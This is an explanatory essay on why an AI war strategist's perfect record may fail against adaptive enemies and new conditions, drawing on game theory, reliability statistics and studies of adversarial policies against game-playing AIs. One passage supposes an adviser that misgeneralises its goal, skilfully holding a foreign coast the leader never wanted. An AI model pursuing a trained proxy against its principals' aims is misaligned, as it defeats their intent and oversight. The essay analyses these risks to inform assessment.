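# Why an AI Strategist's Past Success May Not Carry Over to Adaptive Enemies and New Conditions

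## What an AI strategist's record consists of

An AI strategist is an AI system that proposes or makes decisions about how to fight a campaign or a war. It might choose where to attack, which forces to hold back, and when to stop. Militaries already use AI for parts of this work and may use it for more. Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity's Last Order* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could make war move faster than people can think. A government that cannot follow a system's reasoning in the time available has to judge the system largely by its record.

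Suppose a state's AI adviser has planned 60 contests and won them all. Fifty-four were war games (simulated conflicts) against the state's own officers. The other six were small campaigns against lightly armed militias along the land border. The state now quarrels with a larger country across the sea, which has a modern navy and analysts who followed all six campaigns. The adviser recommends striking first. Several generals object, and the leader replies that the adviser has beaten every one of them. Should the leader follow its recommendation?

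An AI strategist's record consists of its results, the opponents it faced, the conditions in which they met, and the measure used to count each outcome as a win. A score of 60 wins out of 60 gives only the results. With different opponents, conditions or measures, the same 60 wins would be evidence for something else.

### Opponents

The adviser's 54 war-game opponents went to the same staff college and learned the same doctrine. Two systems could each beat such officers 99% of the time, yet one might also beat a foreign navy's planners 99% of the time and the other only 30%. Nobody could tell the two systems apart from games against the officers alone.

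*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) shows that the same player's win rate can vary with its opponent. People and several large language models (LLMs, the text-producing systems behind chatbots) played a repeated game against simple programs, some of which followed a fixed pattern while others adapted. Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 beat the simpler fixed programs far more often than chance would predict, and more often than the people did. Win rates tended to fall as the fixed programs grew more complex, reaching roughly chance level against the most complex one. They were also mostly lower against the adaptive programs. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well score higher.

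In some games, the best plan depends on who else is playing. In Colonel Blotto, the standard example, each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields and the larger force takes each one, so a good division depends on how the others divide theirs. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a Blotto tournament in which human entries outperformed entries written by language models, whether the models supplied a few entries or as many as the humans did. The models' plans obeyed the rules and often looked sensible, but they were poorly suited to what the other entrants did. The most successful human plans concentrated on five battlefields and kept some force on the other four, which worked well against those opponents but might have failed against others.

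A model's temperament can have the same effect. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, describes an earlier tournament of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was ruinous against hostile opponents.

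### Conditions

Conditions are everything about a contest apart from the players, including the terrain, weapons, weather, quality of information and time allowed. A US Air Force experiment shows how much these conditions can contribute to an impressive number.

In September 2025 the Air Force brought software teams and military operators together in Las Vegas for two weeks to draw up courses of action, which are alternative plans for the same task. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the software took under a minute, and that 97 per cent of the best-performing software's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard. Comparing the best software with typical people slightly favours the software.

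The preparation also favoured the software. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) points out that the vendor behind the 97 per cent had standardised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before its software started on the problem. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the people running the exercise announced its effects themselves, such as a closed airfield or a delayed flight. Yet the software had made mistakes about weather in an earlier round that summer. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force on the earlier tools' errors, such as choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

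The 97 per cent result still stands, but it applies to clean data and weather entered by hand, and a headquarters under attack is unlikely to have either. For language models, the conditions also include how a problem is worded. *AI Arms and Influence* cites a study that compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, where the models' choices shifted markedly with how the researchers framed the scenario.

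### The measure of success

The earlier Air Force round also shows how the winner can depend on the scoring rule. The software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. The software won easily on speed and quantity, but it was much less clear whether its plans would work. General Claude conceded that they "weren't necessarily completely viable". The September round measured viability, meaning whether a plan respects limits such as fuel and available forces. That is a better test, but a viable plan can still lose to a competent enemy.

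Military AI research tends to measure what is easy to count. *WARBENCH* (2026), which proposes a new set of tests for language models in military decisions, observes that existing evaluations rely mainly on tactical success. It adds that a system built to maximise enemy casualties or captured territory may repeat the old errors of attrition, in which armies mistook killing the enemy for winning the war. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, likewise warns planners against relying too heavily on quantitative metrics.

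In the invented case, suppose that a "win" meant holding the assigned objective when the contest ended. That definition leaves out the losses suffered in winning and whether the militia came back the following spring. Holding the objective is a proxy, a measure or goal that tracks the intended one in familiar conditions but can diverge from it elsewhere. On the border, where the contests were short and the enemy weak, taking the ground may have brought a tolerable peace every time.

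### Training, and three ways to be misled

A modern AI system gets its skill from training. The system makes an attempt, receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle often repeats millions of times. In self-play, the system improves by playing against copies of itself, so its opposition gets stronger as it does. Google DeepMind (2022) used self-play to train DeepNash, which learned Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, from scratch and reached the all-time top three on the game's largest online platform.

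Self-play needs an accurate simulator that takes little enough computing to run the contest many times. Stratego has one because its rules define the whole game. Simulators of war are only approximations, and the system never practises anything they leave out.

A system is out of distribution when it works in conditions that differ from those in which its makers trained and tested it. The adviser would be out of distribution in a war at sea if its simulator and its six campaigns had covered only land warfare. Some skills carry over, and a system may reason well about unfamiliar situations, but the 60 wins don't directly test whether this one can.

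So the leader could be misled in three ways, and they call for different precautions.

The enemy may adapt by studying how the adviser operates and changing its own behaviour. The analysts across the sea have six campaigns to study. If they notice that the adviser always commits its reserves early, they can offer it a tempting target and wait. The adviser would then lose even though it was as good as it had been on the border.

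Conditions may also change for reasons unrelated to the enemy's skill. An AI adviser that has never had to plan around submarines or supply by ship may do so badly. An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose by moving the fight to wherever the adviser has had the least practice.

The remaining possibility is that the adviser stays competent but pursues something the leader never wanted. If its training rewarded holding ground, it may skilfully seize a foreign coast and keep holding it, even though the leader wanted a short war and a settlement. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they call the loss of skill in new conditions capability misgeneralisation. An adviser prone to either could have the same 60 wins before the war.

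### What militaries use AI for in late 2026

No AI system has a known wartime record as a strategist, but militaries have wide experience with AI in the work that surrounds strategy. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces in the 2026 war with Iran used AI to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and build strike packages, which are groups of aircraft and weapons that carry out an attack together. According to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets, Anthropic's language model Claude added a layer of reasoning inside Maven, and Anduril's Lattice integrated data from sensors.

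Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) classes Maven and Claude as decision support systems, which supply people with intelligence and planning information, not as automated weapons, which can select or engage targets themselves. Newer tools are also officially limited to decision support. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that turn intelligence into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own. In DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), the head of US Transportation Command describes using AI to generate options for moving forces, and the head of the command responsible for nuclear weapons promises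 to keep a human in the loop for decisions.

The closest thing to an AI strategist is probably software that drafts whole plans. DefenseScoop (2025) reported on Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme seeking tools that would draft operations plans and automatically play out courses of action to compare their risks. The Army's COA-GPT is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* still calls it experimental. Such tools draft plans for a commander to amend, which is still some way from deciding how to fight, but they are beginning to do work at the operational level of command. Hochfellner's *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (2026) explains that staffs at this level translate strategic objectives into tactical actions.

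Officials could easily turn this experience into a strategist's record after the fact, and they already describe it in terms of output. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) reports that Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September, and that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure measures tempo, and the credit belongs jointly to the software and to the people who chose the war's aims and approved its strikes. Stanley also said the department is "really good" at tactical uses but not good at linking the supply data it would need for a fight of 90 or 180 days.

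### Where the evidence comes from

AI strategists have no wartime record to examine, so anyone studying how their success might break down has to reason from similar cases.

Games are the clearest part of the record because everyone agrees on who won, and researchers can replay a contest thousands of times while changing only the opponent. Researchers can also study superhuman players. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Straka and Schmid, presents an agent that reached first place on a public leaderboard of more than 5,000 players in a war strategy game where each side sees only part of the map. That ranking is strong evidence of how the agent performs against people who play Generals.io, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against an enemy that has months to study it and whose country is at stake. Researchers can use games to prove that a kind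 of failure is possible even for a very strong player and to show how it happens, but not to determine how often it would happen in a war.

War games and military simulations come closer to real war, but they rest on people's guesses about it. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, admits in Losey (2026), *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, that the service does not really know how to build the fog of war into its games, and cautions that adversaries may think differently from Americans. Niewood hopes AI versions of commanders will help. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts it, because even a model that could mirror human decisions would not capture how weird people are. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, seems right that war games using language models can expose failures, as a stress test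 does, but cannot serve as a safety case, the documented argument that a system is fit for consequential use. The leader therefore learns more from an AI strategist's loss in a war game than from another win.

Such records are now accumulating. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a Marine Corps contest due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, government civilians and contractors will play against an AI commander in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups. The human players get a language model that reviews their games and helps them improve. Four months could be long enough for them to learn how the AI commander tends to play, if the format lets them play it repeatedly.

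Weapons, unlike game-playing systems, face enemies whose lives depend on countering them. Analysts can track the hit rate of a guided shell or a drone as the other side learns to jam it or hide from it. But a weapon makes only narrow choices, so a falling hit rate is better evidence of how quickly enemies learn than of how well a strategist would respond.

Only human commanders have entered a new war against a new enemy after a string of victories. There are few such cases, and historians still argue over why each commander won or lost. A general also usually knows what the government wants from the war without being told explicitly, but nobody can assume that a machine does.

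## What a run of victories can and cannot prove

Sixty wins without a loss are strong evidence that the adviser seldom loses contests like those sixty. A short calculation can put an upper limit on its likely loss rate, but that limit applies to future contests only if they resemble the past ones, and an enemy has good reason to make them different.

### How often the adviser could still lose

If the adviser has the same probability p of losing each contest, regardless of the results of the others, its chance of winning n contests in a row is (1 − p)^n. It would win 60 in a row only about 0.2% of the time if p were 10%, but about 55% of the time if p were 1%. A run of 60 wins is therefore strong evidence against a 10% loss rate but hardly any evidence against a 1% rate.

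Statisticians usually draw the line at the loss rate that would produce such a run 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 wins the bound is about 4.9%, and the shortcut 3/n gives 5%. The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true loss rate could be far lower. Any loss rate above the bound would produce 60 straight wins less than one time in twenty, but this doesn't mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being under 4.9%.

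The rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates how likely the next win is. It assumes at the start that every win rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n straight wins is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 straight wins is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that a player with n wins and no losses will win again. For the adviser, that is 61/62, or 98.4%.

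| Wins, with no losses | 95% upper bound on the loss rate | Shortcut, 3/n | Laplace's chance of winning the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 15 | 18% | 20% | 94.1% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 98.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 99.7% |

The top row matters because only six of the adviser's wins came in real campaigns. Those six wins alone don't rule out that the adviser would lose more than a third of such campaigns.

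Both formulas assume that the next contest is drawn from the same mix of opponents and conditions as the earlier ones, and that each result is a separate piece of evidence. If the 54 war games used nine scenarios six times each, and everyone played them much the same way every time, the staff effectively has only nine separate results from them. Adding the six campaigns makes 15, and the bound rises to 18%.

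A longer run doesn't always fix this. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that test results are independent of one another. On its most cautious analysis, more failure-free tests can eventually reduce confidence that the software is reliable enough, unless there is some chance that the software has no faults. This can happen because a tester would also see a very long string of identical results if the tests kept repeating each other.

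### Opponents who have studied the system

Invented numbers show how badly a perfect record can mislead when the mix of opponents changes. Let the adviser beat every opponent who has not studied it and 30% of those who have. If q is the share of opponents who have studied it, its expected win rate is

(1 − q) × 100% + q × 30%, or 1 − 0.7q.

The adviser wins every time when q is zero and 44% of the time when q is 0.8. It is the same adviser in both cases, and it enters the harder contests with a 100% win record.

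The 60 wins provide some evidence about q, but only about its past value. A loss rate below 4.9% implies that 0.7q was below 4.9%, so at most about 7% of the earlier opponents were the dangerous kind. The leader could probably have learned as much from the list of opponents. The value of q in the next war depends on what foreign analysts have done since, and every publicised victory gives them more material and a stronger motive. Some will look for a counter by practising against a copy of the system, others by studying its old battles.

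The same arithmetic applies to unfamiliar conditions, with q as the share of contests fought in them. However, the adviser's victories may well make prepared opponents more common, while its victories on land don't make battles at sea more common.

### Enemies choose whether to fight

Even if few countries can counter the AI's strategy, those that can may fight most of the wars. Countries settle most disputes without fighting, and the disputes that end in war are unlikely to be a random sample.

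In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out the standard account of bargaining before war. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they fail to reach it is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. A country that knows how to beat its rival's AI strategist has private knowledge of this kind. It could prove this by revealing its method, but then the AI's makers would try to fix the weakness. So the country keeps quiet, the rival mistakes its confidence for a bluff, and neither concedes.

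Suppose there are 1,000 quarrels, again with invented numbers. In 100 of them, the enemy has a counter and fights 90% of the time. In the other 900, the enemy has no counter, knows the adviser's record, and fights only 5% of the time. The first group produces 90 wars and the second 45, so the 10% of enemies with a counter account for two thirds of the wars.

Suppose the adviser beats 30% of the enemies that have a counter and all of those that don't. It would win 93% of the time if every quarrel ended in war, but it wins 53% of the wars that actually happen.

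A more frightening record lowers the win rate. If enemies without a counter become so cautious that they fight only 1% of the time, they account for nine wars instead of 45, and the adviser's win rate in actual wars drops to 36%. The state is no worse off, since it still loses 63 wars and avoids 36 that it would have won. The reputation is worth having because it helps end quarrels peacefully, but it is a poor guide to how the state will fare against an enemy who has seen the record and still refuses to back down.

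Most of the evidence on this problem comes from legal scholars' studies of lawsuits. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), Priest and Klein argued that the cases that reach trial are not a random or representative sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee review four decades of later work in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025) and find that this central claim has held up well. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions, has held up much less well. It is therefore not a sound basis for expecting an AI strategist to win about half its wars.

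In the legal model closest to the adviser's position, a plaintiff makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a defendant who knows how strong the case is. Defendants who expect to lose accept. Those who go to court are harder to beat, so the plaintiff wins a smaller share of trials than it would if every case were tried. An enemy with a secret counter is like the informed defendant.

Klerman and Lee regard a study of medical malpractice by Studdert and Mello as perhaps the best test of selection. Experts read the files of both settled and tried claims and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Hospitals and doctors were therefore more likely to go to trial when they had a good defence. By contrast, *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee,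 2018) found that settlements and court awards in New York were remarkably similar. This may mean that selection there is small or absent, although the paper also showed that versions of the standard models could fit the data.

Wars differ from lawsuits in ways that could weaken the effect. No court enforces a peace settlement, so a war can start because one side cannot trust the other to keep its word later, which is Fearon's other main explanation for war. Such a war can start even if the enemy has no counter. Some enemies fight out of overconfidence, and the adviser's past success may carry over fully against them. It also matters who starts the war. In the invented case, the adviser recommends striking first, so the enemy will not choose the date. But the enemy has had six campaigns to study and a chance to make concessions, and the leader ought to ask why it has not made any.

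### What safety engineers learned from failure-free operation

Decades ago, engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced the question of how much an unbroken record proves. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

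Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run without failure should give it only an even chance of running equally long again without one. Laplace's reasoning gives almost the same result for the adviser. After 60 straight wins, its chance of winning the next contest is 98.4%, but its chance of winning another 60 in a row is 61/121, or just over 50%. Handing over strategy for a generation is therefore much riskier than deferring to the adviser once.

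No government expects one-in-a-billion reliability from its generals, and a leader might accept a 5% risk of defeat if the alternatives were bad enough. Fifty-nine straight wins are enough to put the upper bound on that risk below 5%. Gathering enough evidence is therefore a smaller problem for an AI strategist than for aircraft engineers, who cannot gather enough to show the reliability they need.

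Littlewood and Strigini's other condition, that test cases be statistically representative of later use, is harder to meet. They add that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software. Programs fail on specific and non-obvious combinations of events. An enemy can deliberately search for such combinations, which an aircraft would encounter by accident.

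Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run in simulation much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from over a million years to 16 days. But they warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone must also determine whether each answer was right. These problems may keep the exception from covering a strategist that makes one large decision a month.

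Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject and agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They thought the doubt was now whether the test equipment could be trusted, including the part that judges whether results are correct. In a simulated war, that part has to work out who would have won, which is what people disagree about before a real war.

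### What a varied record would add

A long record still has value, and the leader has a better argument than the generals may like, because the decision concerns one war rather than another 60. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how far a clean record can justify a limited next step. Its main example is a fleet of self-driving vehicles that expands gradually as it runs without accidents.

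The assessor begins with the probability, judged before operation starts, that the system has no dangerous design fault. For the remaining probability, the assessor assumes whatever pattern of faults would make the prediction most pessimistic. An assessor who starts at 50% can then have 95% confidence in a further clean run one fifth as long as the past one, which for the adviser would be 12 more contests. Even a starting figure of about 7% supports the same confidence for a further run 4% as long, or two contests. The method helps much less with long forecasts. For 95% confidence in a run 100 times as long as the record, the assessor must already be about 95% sure that the system has no such fault, so the record adds almost nothing.

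A strategist that could never produce a losing plan is hard to believe in, and Bishop and colleagues think a zero chance of failure is plausible only for very simple systems. They do allow for a system with a tiny failure rate. On that assumption, a modest forecast from 60 wins is reasonable, as long as the next contest resembles the earlier ones. As an example of conditions that differ, they describe a vehicle tested only in summer, whose record is not a fair sample of how it would perform in winter.

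So the leader's case depends on the variety of opponents beaten, and a large total of wins can include little variety. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing the machine-learning parts of self-driving cars, keeps a separate failure rate for each kind of situation instead of one overall rate. If the adviser's 60 wins were spread evenly over six kinds of opponent, there would be ten wins against each, which is consistent with a loss rate of up to 26% against that kind. Bringing the bound below 5% for every kind would take 59 wins against each, or 354 in all. This calculation is somewhat harsh, because skill against one kind of enemy is usually some evidence of skill against another, but it is the right one when an enemy can choose which kind to be.

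Even a few wins against prepared opponents would be strong evidence. If the adviser's true win rate against opponents who had studied it were 30%, as in the earlier example, it would win three such contests in a row only 2.7% of the time. Three wins would therefore do more to ease the leader's worry than the 60 already on file, and nine would bring the bound on its loss rate against such opponents below 30%. The opponents would need the adviser's past games, months to study them, and a meaningful reward for beating it. They should also come from outside the staff college, and at least some should choose the terrain and when to play, because that choice makes real enemies dangerous. If one opponent finds a counter, the others should be allowed to copy it, since allies at war would share it too.

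The file would also have to contain more than wins and losses. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that either lets a car proceed or intervenes, and that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They found that when a log shows that a failure occurred but not which kind, even an assessor who uses it cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A record of wins leaves out even more, including how close the adviser came to losing and whether its opponents were getting closer. Salako and Muhammad also point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake. Similarly, a quick victory after a first strike doesn't prove that the strike was necessary.

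Each entry should also identify the software version. Bishop and colleagues' basic calculation holds only while neither the system nor its use changes, although evidence from an older version can still count if the makers can show that the changes made the system no worse. If the makers retrain an adviser after every campaign, the current version may be better than the one that won the first 30 contests, but those wins are the earlier version's record. Officers who played against the adviser repeatedly may have learned some of its tendencies. That would make the latest war games the most valuable part of the record, provided someone recorded who played in them and what those players already knew.

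## How an opponent finds a winning reply to a stronger player

A country can beat the adviser without being better at war in general. It only needs a plan that works against this adviser, even if that plan would fail against anyone else. Game theory has exact terms for such a plan and for how much harm it can do.

### Best response and exploitability

Let u(x, y) be a strategist's average result when it plays strategy x and its opponent plays y. Suppose also that the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. The opponent's best response to x is then whichever y makes u(x, y) smallest. The value of the game, v, is the highest average result the strategist can guarantee against every possible opponent:

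v = max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)]

The exploitability of x is how far the strategist's result falls below v when x meets its best response:

exploitability(x) = v − min over y of u(x, y)

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Neither player has an advantage, so v is 0. If a pool of opponents plays scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, a player who always chooses rock averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0, or +0.25 a game. No strategy does better against this pool, but a newcomer who always plays paper beats the rock player every time.

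| Strategy | Average against the pool | Average against its best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock two thirds of the time, scissors one third | +0.17 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| All three equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ranking based on the pool would put the most exploitable strategy first, because the habit that beats the pool is the same one the newcomer exploits. Mixing the three moves equally can't be exploited, but it earns 0 against everyone, including weak opponents.

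A program's average score doesn't show how badly it can lose to a particular opponent. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) compared 43 programs in matches of 1,000 rounds. One program, Phasenbott, won by an average of 232 points but lost by 112 to its toughest opponent among the 43. Another, Greenberg, had the highest average, 288, and lost by only about 4 to its toughest opponent.

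Testing a program against existing opponents also tends to understate how badly it can lose. The most damaging opponent in the pool beat a program by an average of 316 points. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents specifically to beat each program, the average rose to 420.

Much stronger players have had the same problem. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes poker programs that were among the best of their type but lost more to a fairly simple search for counters than they would have lost by folding every hand. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe in which players write orders in secret and reveal them together. In a two-player version, DORA scored 78% against top human players after a correction for luck, even though the humans could practise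 against it beforehand. The researchers then stopped DORA from learning and trained another program solely to beat it, which won 90.5% of the time.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain why beating DORA was easier than building it. When players move simultaneously, a player who wants to be safe against everyone must choose each option with the right frequency, so that no opponent gains by guessing what they will do. A program that only has to beat one fixed opponent doesn't need to balance its choices this way.

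### Whether stronger players are harder to counter

In rock-paper-scissors no move is best, since each move beats one of the others and loses to the other. This is an example of non-transitivity, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If war were fully transitive, the leader could rank the adviser and its enemies on a single scale of skill and trust the adviser against everyone below it.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of non-transitivity at that level. The shape is widest among middling players and narrows towards the best ones, where the stronger player usually wins regardless of style. It also narrows at the bottom, among players who lose to almost everyone.

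They prove that the middle can be extremely wide. In Go, two players could use their early stones as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following, then win or lose according to a prearranged table. The board has room for about 1,000 bits of this code, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next, though nobody would play them in earnest.

The evidence for the narrow top is experimental. For most of the games they studied, the researchers generated about 1,000 programs of varying strength, played them against each other and found the expected shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in large collections of online chess games, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

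If war had this shape, a very strong adviser would be hard to beat with a clever counter. There are two reasons to doubt that it does. One is that Colonel Blotto, the game of dividing a force among battlefields, was an exception in the same experiments. Better Blotto players had to mix more plans to stay safe from counters. Blotto is much simpler than war, but every commander also has to decide how to divide a force.

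The other reason is that the experiments sampled players who were trying to play well in general (along with some who were trying to lose), not opponents trained to beat one particular champion. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such opponents in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their program beat a superhuman Go program but lost to amateurs, which forms a cycle because the superhuman program beats amateurs. Even if strong players seldom meet their counters by chance, as Czarnecki and colleagues found, a determined enemy may still be able to construct one.

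### What an opponent needs

To find a winning reply, an opponent usually has to watch the system, get a copy of it or some way to query it, model how it decides, search for replies and test them. Each of these steps is harder in war than in a game.

A player can quickly learn to exploit an opponent by watching it, if the opponent is simple and doesn't change. In small versions of poker, some of the methods in *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) learned to exploit a fixed opponent within 10 to 20 hands, though one did much worse against an opponent that kept changing. The analysts across the sea have only six campaigns to study, but each contains many decisions, so they may have seen the adviser commit its reserves dozens of times. However, they don't know what information it had each time, or which decisions a general made instead.

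An enemy with a copy of the AI strategist can practise against it as often as it likes. Wang and colleagues could run their Go opponent on any position they chose, but could not see the numbers inside it. Even an imitation can be useful for practice. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) wanted to train a program to exploit SearchBot, their agent for the full seven-player game. SearchBot took at least a minute per turn, too slow for training, so they built a fast imitation from records of its games. The exploiting program scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation, whereas an equal player would score about 14.3%. The imitation was weaker than SearchBot, so the same method would probably have gained less against the original.

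Two of the world's leading Diplomacy players could not exploit SearchBot. They scored 39.1% against six copies of an older program but only 5.7% against six SearchBots, over 35 games each. An enemy that has to rely on its officers' ingenuity may therefore be much less dangerous than one that can practise against the adviser's software. An enemy could get that software by stealing it or by capturing a machine that runs it. If the adviser were built on a commercial language model, the enemy could also query the public version, though that version would lack the military's data and instructions.

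Without a copy, the enemy needs a model of the adviser's habits, and acting on a wrong model is risky. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) warns that a player who plays only to beat its estimate of an opponent can become highly exploitable itself. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a more cautious method, which assumes that the opponent follows the model only with some probability and may otherwise do anything. This method needs many observations, which a country at peace with the adviser's state would struggle to collect. Inside information would help more. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), a player receives advice about its opponent's learning algorithm and uses it to work out a better reply.

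The search for a winning reply can be very hard. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no efficient algorithm can find the best way to play against a standard learning opponent in every game. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) likewise treats exact best responses as too hard to compute in large games and trains programs to find approximate ones. This difficulty offers only modest protection, because an enemy can win with a reply that is far from the best. A bigger obstacle in war is that the enemy has to search in a simulator, which may be as inaccurate as the adviser's.

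The opponent then has to test a candidate reply. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, a program that had just beaten the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, to see whether anyone could consistently exploit it. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It won 99.4% of them, including 3,140 games that were counted as wins because its opponents abandoned them. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

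OpenAI Five played 459 games before humans first beat it, according to GamesBeat. One team then won ten in a row by "split-pushing", or attacking in several places at once, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. Irpan (2019) had predicted that somebody would find a trick the program handled badly, and noted how few games AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record against Go professionals covered. The adviser's record also covers 60 games, so it is hardly any evidence against a loss rate as low as OpenAI Five's 0.6%.

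No country can fight 459 wars to find a weakness in an AI strategist. People die in failed trials, and a successful trial reveals the method. Countries can learn something from skirmishes, exercises and their allies' wars, but these are poor substitutes. The shortage of trials is probably the best reason to think an AI strategist's advantage could last for some time. That reason would be weaker if an enemy had a copy of the AI, because the enemy could then run most of its trials in private.

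### Opponents who react

So far the adviser has stayed the same while its enemies studied it. It could instead learn from its own results, and how well this works depends on whether the opponent reacts to what it does. The weather doesn't react to a fleet's movements, but an enemy may well attack because the fleet sailed last week.

Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, meaning how much worse it did than if it had made the same best choice in every round. Let f_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after the learner has made choices x_1 to x_t. Over T rounds, with averages taken if the learner chooses at random,

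regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), y)

The second sum replaces the learner's current choice with y but leaves its earlier choices alone. That makes sense if the opponent ignores those choices. If the opponent reacts to them, the comparison describes something that could never have happened, in which the learner secretly plays y while its opponent responds to the choices it really made. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore define policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by playing y from the start, with the opponent reacting to that instead:

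policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

A version of the paper's main example fits the leader's decision. Suppose the adviser opens with a surprise attack and the other country resolves never to make peace. The adviser loses nothing in the first month and 1 in each later month, whatever it does. After 100 months it has lost 99. Its ordinary regret is zero, since no different move in any single month would have helped against an enemy already determined to fight. Its policy regret is 99, since with any other opening it would have lost nothing in all 100 months.

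If reviewers ask after an action how another plan would have fared against the enemy's actual moves, they are measuring something close to ordinary regret, and they would find no fault with this adviser.

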